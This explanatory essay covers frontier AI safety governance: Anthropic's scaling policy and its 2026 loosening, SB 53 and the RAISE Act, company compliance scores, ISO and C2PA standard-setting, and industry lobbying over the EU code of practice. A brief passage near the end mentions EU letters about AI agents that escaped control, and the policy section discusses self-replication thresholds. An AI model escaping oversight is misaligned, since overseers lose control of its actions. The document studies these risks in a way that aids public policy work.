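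In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

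The researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, were already developing the idea, and ARC Evals advised Anthropic on the details.

The policy was unusually exact about testing. Anthropic would test a model every three months and whenever its "effective compute" (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It also aimed for the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. If the ability would appear at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100. A model at 99 units might not trigger the warning, but its next test would come by 396 units, before it reached 600.

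If a test gave a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, unless closer analysis showed that the test was overly conservative. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

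### From Seoul to California and New York

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral from France, Naver from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

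The pledge kept the structure of Anthropic's policy but removed the numbers. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each framework had to name the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a risk below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

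At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The countries do not appear to have published any, so companies still set their own.

California made safety frameworks compulsory with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency much more. SB 53 followed that approach, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

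New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
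|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Defined in the policy | Each company sets its own | Each company sets and publishes its own | Much as in California |
| Tests | After every fourfold growth in effective compute and every three months | Before release and, where appropriate, during training | The company describes its tests and its use of outside assessors | Much as in California |
| Safeguards | Listed for each level | Each company explains how it will choose them | The company describes them and must do what it has described | Much as in California |
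| Condition for stopping | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | None | None |
| Enforcement | The company's own board and staff | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The laws did add provisions that the voluntary documents lacked. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than Anthropic set in 2023. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must also follow their published frameworks.

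That last duty gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework says it will stop training if a model passes a certain test, while another's says only that senior managers will meet to discuss the result. If both models pass and both companies keep training, only the first company has broken the law. It could have avoided this by rewriting its framework first, because SB 53 allows changes as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

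### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic had been loosening its policy for some time. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the second version, of October 2024, dropped the sixfold margin and moved the regular tests from every three months to every six. The company said the old timetable had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Under the same version, a model's ability to copy itself no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

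Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic attributed the change to competition. It argued that if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that some safeguards that the highest levels would require may be out of reach for any single company. It cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate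 hostile to regulation.

Anthropic had also found thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the uncertain result did not persuade them.

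In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give another argument for the change. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring heavy costs or even a pause. They also point out that the pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

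Many people had still understood the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the pledge was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

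Williams and Freund at first criticized the change but came to view it more positively. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept, and they value the two documents Anthropic now publishes. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals. Still, if Anthropic discloses a high risk and then justifies going ahead, that will not alarm governments as a pause would. Anthropic also sets its own goals and usually assesses its own performance.

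The argument about competition is serious, but it applies to almost any promise that puts a single company at a disadvantage, and it applied just as much in 2023. Uncertainty about the tests is a weaker reason for dropping the pause. The original policy dealt with uncertainty by treating an early warning as sufficient reason to act, and Anthropic says it took precautions in doubtful cases. Uncertainty better explains why the thresholds failed to persuade outsiders than why the company could no longer commit to a pause.

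### What remained after the change

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and some conditional promises to delay. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, it will delay in two situations until its own safeguards are good enough. The first is when Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that situation, it will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

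Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Clear evidence of a lasting lead would be rare, because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The second condition fails if a single competitor is careless. In all other cases, the policy commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider" a pause.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic said that no incident or specific risk had prompted the delay.

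This shows that a company can slow down without a pledge. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required the delay, and no published condition determines when it ends. The delay may also have cost the company little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose on the news.

Amodei (2026) called for laws on risk assessment, testing and the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release or a company's internal use of a model. That would restore a condition for stopping and move the decision from the company to regulators, as Anthropic's argument about competition also implies. Williams and Freund had criticised Anthropic in the spring for not pushing hard enough for such rules.

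Anthropic's February change did not alter the wording of any public text. SB 53 and the RAISE Act had no stopping condition for the change to weaken, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI does not depend on Anthropic's policy either. The Seoul commitments still contain the promise not to develop or deploy, which Anthropic's policy no longer clearly matches, but no one is responsible for ruling on whether the policy breaks it.

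The indirect effects may matter more. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. Legislators who want to put a condition for stopping into law will also find it harder to argue that the industry already accepts one.

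### Do companies keep their promises?

The most systematic study of compliance covers earlier promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was about 53%. For securing model weights against theft, the average was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

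The study measures how far an outsider can confirm that a company kept its word, so a zero does not prove that the company left its models unprotected. Some companies may have good security that they never describe. Outside confirmation is especially important for voluntary commitments because no regulator checks compliance. The authors recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence as part of any future commitment.

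The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute's staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows each company's overall grade and score (an A is worth 4.0) next to its grade for safety frameworks alone.

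| Company | Overall | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. It does not show that the other three were following Anthropic's example. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, but had still not published a framework more than a year after the deadline. The Index also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

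These grades are expert opinions, and the institute campaigns for much stricter limits on advanced AI. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Findings that anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a framework, deserve more trust than the difference between a C and a C+.

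### How a specification becomes an international standard

SB 53 also requires companies to explain how their frameworks use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The last category could include the Frontier Model Forum's reports on frameworks. International standards must go through a more formal procedure in which countries vote.

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country has one member, its national standards body. A project normally goes through these steps:

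| Step | Who acts | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a partner organisation suggests a new standard | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve, and four or five of them promise experts |
| Working group | Experts whom national bodies have nominated write a draft | The group agrees that the draft is ready |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments, and the working group answers them | Consensus, meaning no sustained opposition on important points |
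| National vote | All national bodies can vote on a draft international standard, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members say yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Publication | ISO edits and sells the standard | A second vote, if the text has changed in substance |

A draft can meet one of the two conditions in the national vote and fail the other. Suppose 32 of the committee's members vote, 22 for the draft and 10 against. That is 69% in favour, which meets the first condition. Eight other countries also vote, six for and two against. Of all 40 votes, 12 are against, or 30%, which is too many to meet the second condition, so the draft fails. A minority can therefore send a draft back, but it needs many countries, and a company that dislikes the text has to persuade national bodies to vote against it.

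An organisation with a finished specification can sometimes skip the early steps and go straight to the national vote. This saves time, but national experts then see a complete text, so it is easier for them to ask for corrections than for a different approach.

### The case of C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a specification for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in February 2021. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony later joined its steering committee.

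Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the system. The camera attaches a record of the device and the time, computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs both with a cryptographic key. A newspaper crops the picture, and its software adds a second signed record. A reader's browser can check the signatures and show both steps. If someone changes the image without adding a record, the fingerprint no longer matches. An AI image generator can use the same method to label its output.

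The system shows who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the scene was real, because someone can photograph a staged event. Taking a screenshot loses the record, and websites can strip it out, so a missing record doesn't show whether a file is authentic.

The C2PA coalition published the first full version of its specification in January 2022, less than a year after it formed. The ISO process has been much slower. ISO's catalogue still listed the project, ISO 22144, as under development in 2025. It belongs to the committee on document formats, not the AI committee. It can be cited as an international standard once the catalogue shows stage code 60.60, which marks a published standard. Codes that start with 40 or 50 mark drafts on which countries are still voting. Part of C2PA's approach is already in a published standard, the JPEG committee's ISO/IEC 21617-1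 on trust in images, which appeared in January 2025 and builds on the coalition's work.

By then, camera makers, Adobe and several AI developers had built the specification into their products without waiting for ISO. This gives the coalition a strong position in the ISO process, because a national body that proposed a different design would be asking companies to rebuild products that people already use.

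Some choices in the specification are political as well as technical. A record that names the photographer helps a newspaper prove its sources, but could also help a dictatorship find a witness. WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to film abuses, raised this danger from inside the coalition and led its work on possible harms. The 2024 version took personal identity out of the core specification and left it to optional additions. A non-profit can therefore influence an industry specification if it joins early and has staff who can keep up with the work.

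Software shows a signature as trusted only if the signer's certificate comes from an approved list, and the coalition runs the official list. A large camera maker can easily meet the conditions, but a small news site or the volunteers behind a free photo editor may find them expensive. Readers could come to distrust honest pictures that lack an approved signature.

### Who sits on the committees

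SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, has roughly 40 voting countries and more than 20 observers, according to ISO's public list of members. The American standards body runs the committee's secretariat. The list includes only countries, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the experts in a national delegation work for companies. A multinational company can also have employees in several delegations.

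Better membership figures exist for JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

The count comes from a critic of industry. It groups consultancies with the companies that develop AI, although some consultants mainly serve public bodies. It also relies on a list of members, which does not show who attends the meetings or writes the text. But regular attendance takes paid time, so the companies' share of the drafting is more likely to be above their share of the seats than below it.

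JTC 21 matters more than most committees because of its link to the EU's AI Act. If a company follows a JTC 21 standard that the European Commission has accepted, the Act presumes that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission can refuse a standard it finds inadequate, but it then has to wait for a new one or write its own specification.

### What it costs to take part

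Most experts on standards committees receive no pay from the committee, so an employer has to cover their time. Suppose an expert works on a three-year project for half a day a week, 44 weeks a year. That comes to 66 full days. At €500 a day, the rate in the earlier example of software maintainers, the time is worth €33,000. Two trips a year at €2,000 each add €12,000, bringing the total to €45,000. A large company can pay this for several people as an ordinary business cost, but it may be more than a volunteer's income for a year.

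Academics face different obstacles. Universities usually promote researchers for publications, and a standard does not name its authors. Committee drafts are also confidential, so researchers cannot easily publish or teach from the work while it is under way. ISO charges for the finished standards. Its standard on managing AI within an organisation costs roughly 200 Swiss francs and refers to others that cost extra. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that people should have free access to European standards that form part of EU law, but the ruling does not make ISO's other standards free.

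To help write AI standards, a poorer country needs a national standards body with enough staff to follow AI, local experts to advise it, and money for fees. If it joins only as an observer, it can comment but is not a voting member of the committee. Experts in Nairobi or Dhaka may also have to attend online meetings at times that suit Europe and North America. The country may later have to apply standards it had no part in writing, because foreign customers demand them.

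Some funding helps people attend standards meetings. The EU pays part of the costs of four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in European standards work, though they cannot vote. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, gives grants to individual experts. ISO trains staff from developing countries and pays for some of their travel. Even with this support, a consumer group with one expert cannot follow ten working groups.

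### Should industry write the first draft?

As with the definition of an incident, companies know what their engineers can build and measure. They also adopt rules more readily when they have helped write them. C2PA supports both points, since a working specification existed within a year and the companies that wrote it put it into their own products.

The argument about speed is weaker once an official committee takes over. The European Commission wanted the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and JTC 21 missed that date despite its many industry experts. Lawmakers have since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Companies that did not want these duties had little reason to hurry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by allowing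 publication without a final vote. These steps save time but give outsiders fewer chances to object.

Critics of industry drafting argue that standards committees settle questions of value as if they were technical. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would take place in standards bodies. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt similarly warn that industry's role in setting standards, together with the wide discretion the Act leaves to companies, could weaken the limits on what AI agents may do.

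A hypothetical standard for software that sorts job applications shows the problem. In a test with 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women, the software wrongly rejects 50 of the men (10%) and 75 of the women (15%). It passes if the standard allows a gap of five percentage points and fails if the standard allows only three. Engineers can say how to measure the gap and how much it would cost to reduce, but they have no special knowledge of how much unequal treatment a society should accept, and those who work for the seller have an interest in allowing the larger gap.

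Elected lawmakers cannot settle every such number, because a single standard may contain dozens. But they could require the committee to list the choices that affect people's rights or safety and to explain who gains and who loses under each option. The committee would still decide how to measure the gap between men and women. A regulator or parliament would then choose in public between three points and five, after hearing from job applicants as well as the companies that sell the software.

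## Drafting rules with all three groups: the EU code for general-purpose AI

When the EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, it tried to avoid leaving such choices to company engineers. Independent experts, most of them academics, controlled the text, while AI developers, open-source organisations, campaign groups and other academics commented on it. The code explains how a provider can meet its duties under the AI Act. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a tool to help companies comply while other bodies develop the technical standards.

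The code belongs to EU law, but people and companies from outside the EU played a large part in it. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, chaired one of the working groups, and three vice-chairs worked at North American universities. Most of the frontier developers that signed are American. A company that sells one model worldwide will probably test it once, so a promise made under the code can affect users outside the EU. Other governments may copy the text or the procedure, since no other public body seems to have drafted AI rules with so many outside participants.

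### How the drafting worked

In July 2024 the AI Office opened a consultation and invited outsiders to join the drafting, and about 1,000 took part. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.

| Step | Date | Time for comments | Responses |
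|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | July to September 2024 | About seven weeks | 427 submissions |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 survey responses |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, including the Christmas holidays | 336 survey responses |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Comments closed on 30 March |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

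After each draft, participants sent written comments and attended online meetings, and the chairs and vice-chairs then revised the text. Nobody voted, so the chairs could judge arguments on their merits rather than by how many participants made them. But they had to keep the large developers interested, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have achieved little.

The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025. The final text came about ten weeks late, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. No further public draft appeared in the more than three months between the last round of comments and publication. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* claims that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The article argues against the companies' lobbying, and only the AI Office's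 records could confirm the claim. If the claim is true, the companies could object to wording that other participants had not seen.

### What the final code requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form where providers record facts such as a model's size, training data and energy use, for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting web data, to respect machine-readable requests not to train on a work, and to forbid users from infringing copyright.

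The safety chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments build on safety frameworks that companies had already developed. A signatory lists the risks of its model, tests for them and decides whether they are acceptable. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they are. California and New York left such a condition out of their laws. Under the code, however, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model and notify it of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

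Parts of the code still needed explanation long after the chairs had finished, including Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of the commitment and a detailed checklist. The commitment divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of product might own it, a chief risk officer might monitor it and internal auditors might check the others' work. A small provider cannot easily fill four such posts, and the analysis covers the principle of proportionality for such cases. The 1,000 participants who commented on the drafts had no comparable role in interpreting the final text.

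### Who signed, and what a signature does

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the member states judged the code adequate. By then 26 companies had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed. Companies can join at any time, and the Commission keeps a current list of signatories.

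Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must follow the Act either way. A provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission has warned that it may face more requests for information. For signatories, the AI Office mainly checks whether they keep to the code, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission promised to be somewhat patient in the first year with companies that had signed but not yet put everything into practice. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

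The Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents are an early test of the code, because both companies had signed the commitment to report serious incidents. Commissioner Virkkunen said she had learned of some cases from the press, which suggests that the reports were incomplete or that the companies did not think those cases met the definition of a serious incident.

### Who could talk to the chairs

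In April 2025, before the code was final, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting. The report draws on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, and argues that large technology companies used structural advantages to weaken the code.

Model providers' main advantage was a set of workshops at which the chairs met only with them. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were American companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Mistral and a few other European developers also received invitations.

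About 350 other organisations, including academics, small firms and civil society groups, had to use the working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, but sources told the investigators that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during meetings. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, they could react to a speaker only with emojis.

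They also struggled to find allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying the process, later filed a formal request for documents to find out which civil society groups had taken part and what they had contributed.

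Deadlines also caused problems. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after that draft, and according to van der Geest, the organisers then told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence helped to legitimise it. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and said it favoured the AI industry.

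The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Several of the campaigners' sources are anonymous, but van der Geest and Pfister Fetz gave their names, and their complaints concern things that hundreds of participants could see. The provider workshops are harder to judge from outside. According to the investigation's sources, the organisers promised to share the minutes with the other participants but did not. Those minutes would show whether the companies used the workshops to explain technical problems or to bargain over how much they would have to do.

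### Consultants with ties to the providers

The AI Office also gave a contract for outside help to two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. An earlier press report said Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models as clients, but Corporate Europe Observatory found closer ties to such providers than the report suggested.

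In 2023, Wavestone announced that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, while working on the code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to CEPS's research priorities.

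How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If each of the 336 responses to the second draft had run to five pages, the chairs would have had 1,680 pages to read in a few weeks, alongside their ordinary jobs, and would naturally have relied on summaries. A consultant could then have influenced the code without drafting any of it, by summarising some objections in more detail than others. The investigation does not show that anyone did so.

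Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He still thought the ties could be a political problem, and considered it important whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it had performed, and the other two did not reply.

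In June 2025, the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Kroet reported their argument that the Commission should have rejected the bid because its own tender barred companies with conflicting interests that might harm their performance of the contract. They could cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before it hired the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. A later case, about a merger-policy study by a competition consultancy, helped them less, because the European Ombudsman (2023) closed it with the finding that no further inquiries were justified.

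The complaint about the code does not appear to have led to a published inquiry or decision. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho presented her annual report for 2025, she named three open inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and differences between the Act and the code. None was about the consultants. The accusation therefore remains untested, and the complaint is not a finding against them.

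### The providers' side

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, as a little over 30 companies were on the list for the provider workshops, about 8% of the nearly 400 approved organisations. But the number of participants is a poor measure of influence when 30 of them can speak directly to the chairs and the rest compete for ten questions.

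A better argument for giving providers separate time is that they have to carry out the code, and only their engineers know, for example, whether they can run a proposed test on a model that is still in training. They will also speak more freely about security when no competitor or journalist is listening. The AI Act gives providers the leading role in drafting codes and says only that others may support the process. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, told the investigators that the arrangement may have been a compromise in which the organisers included civil society, which the law did not require, and in return gave providers direct access.

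As with standards, that expertise covers cost and feasibility, but not which harms matter. Providers also had bargaining power that no other group had, because they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative expected the chairs to give the companies "enough to get them to sign", but Meta still did not sign.

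The companies also had help from the US government. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The chairs had no way to weigh that kind of pressure against a survey response.

### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Companies objected most often that the drafts added duties the Act does not contain. *AI Act Code of Practice*, a German position paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, expressed concern that the code would undermine the Act's balance between supporting innovation and demanding compliance. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the law made the opposite complaint to Virkkunen in March 2025, saying that the drafts were "reinterpreting and narrowing" the text that Parliament and the member states had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor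 of Big Tech* (2025).

Critics who say the code requires more than the Act and critics who say it requires less can both be right about different clauses, because the Act is vague. A company that finds the code too demanding can decline to sign it and show that it complies with the Act in another way, although it will then face more questions. But where the code requires too little, a signatory may fail to do something the Act requires, and the AI Office may not notice because it is checking against the code.

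The AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy a model consumes in development, but the code allegedly allows exceptions. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She closed it in October. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026), but her office cannot force it to change the code.

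### One clause through four texts

The treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination illustrates how the code changed. For example, many recruitment firms might use a model that ranks job applicants with Turkish names lower than others with the same qualifications. The table shows what the model's provider would have been asked to do under each version of the code.

| Version | Place of discrimination | What the provider would have to do |
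|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | Assess and reduce the risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the list, which now stood above a weaker category of additional risks | Assess and reduce the risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | In the weaker category, "for potential consideration" | Check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
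| Final code, July 2025 | An example under five broad types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights | Consider it when listing possible risks, and assess it fully only after concluding that it is systemic |

The best-documented requests came between the second and third drafts, when Google and Microsoft each sent papers to EU member states asking for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they made the request in identical wording. The third draft made the change. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested, as did civil society groups, which objected that the draft made measures against abuses of fundamental rights voluntary. The final code partly reversed the change by requiring providers to consider discrimination, but only four risks are always on the mandatory list: chemical, biological, radiological and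 nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The companies had a legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate just as badly as a new one. But the same definition refers to negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing systemic risks. A popular model can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of firms at once, unlike a small model with few users. The chairs could reasonably have decided either way. They do not appear to have published a full explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the legal argument or the threat not to sign persuaded them.

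The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, perhaps through a trade association that gave both the same text. It does not prove that their papers caused the change, let alone that the result amounts to capture. The chairs had hundreds of other comments on the second draft, and some may have made the same point. Similarly, the protests came before the partial reversal in the final version but may not have caused it. The evidence is of the same kind in both cases, so it does not justify blaming lobbying for the third draft while crediting good arguments for the final code.

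The change still matters for the applicants in the example. If the provider decides that the bias is not a systemic risk, the company that builds the recruitment software becomes responsible for finding it. Civil society groups had objected to this shift, calling it an old aim of the large companies. The software company does not have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Before then, the Act might not require either company to test the model for this bias, though ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employers.

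### What academics gained and lost

A few academics gained more influence than any other participants, because they held most of the 13 chair and vice-chair posts and decided on the wording. They had to consider the companies' views, but a company could change the text only by persuading them. Their names are also public, unlike those of the members of many standards committees.

Most other academics had no such influence. They were among the 350 organisations without access to the provider workshops, and a university researcher with a question needed enough other people to vote for it. Having academics as chairs therefore did not mean that universities in general were heard. A specialist in hiring discrimination, for example, could write a long response without learning whether any chair had read it.

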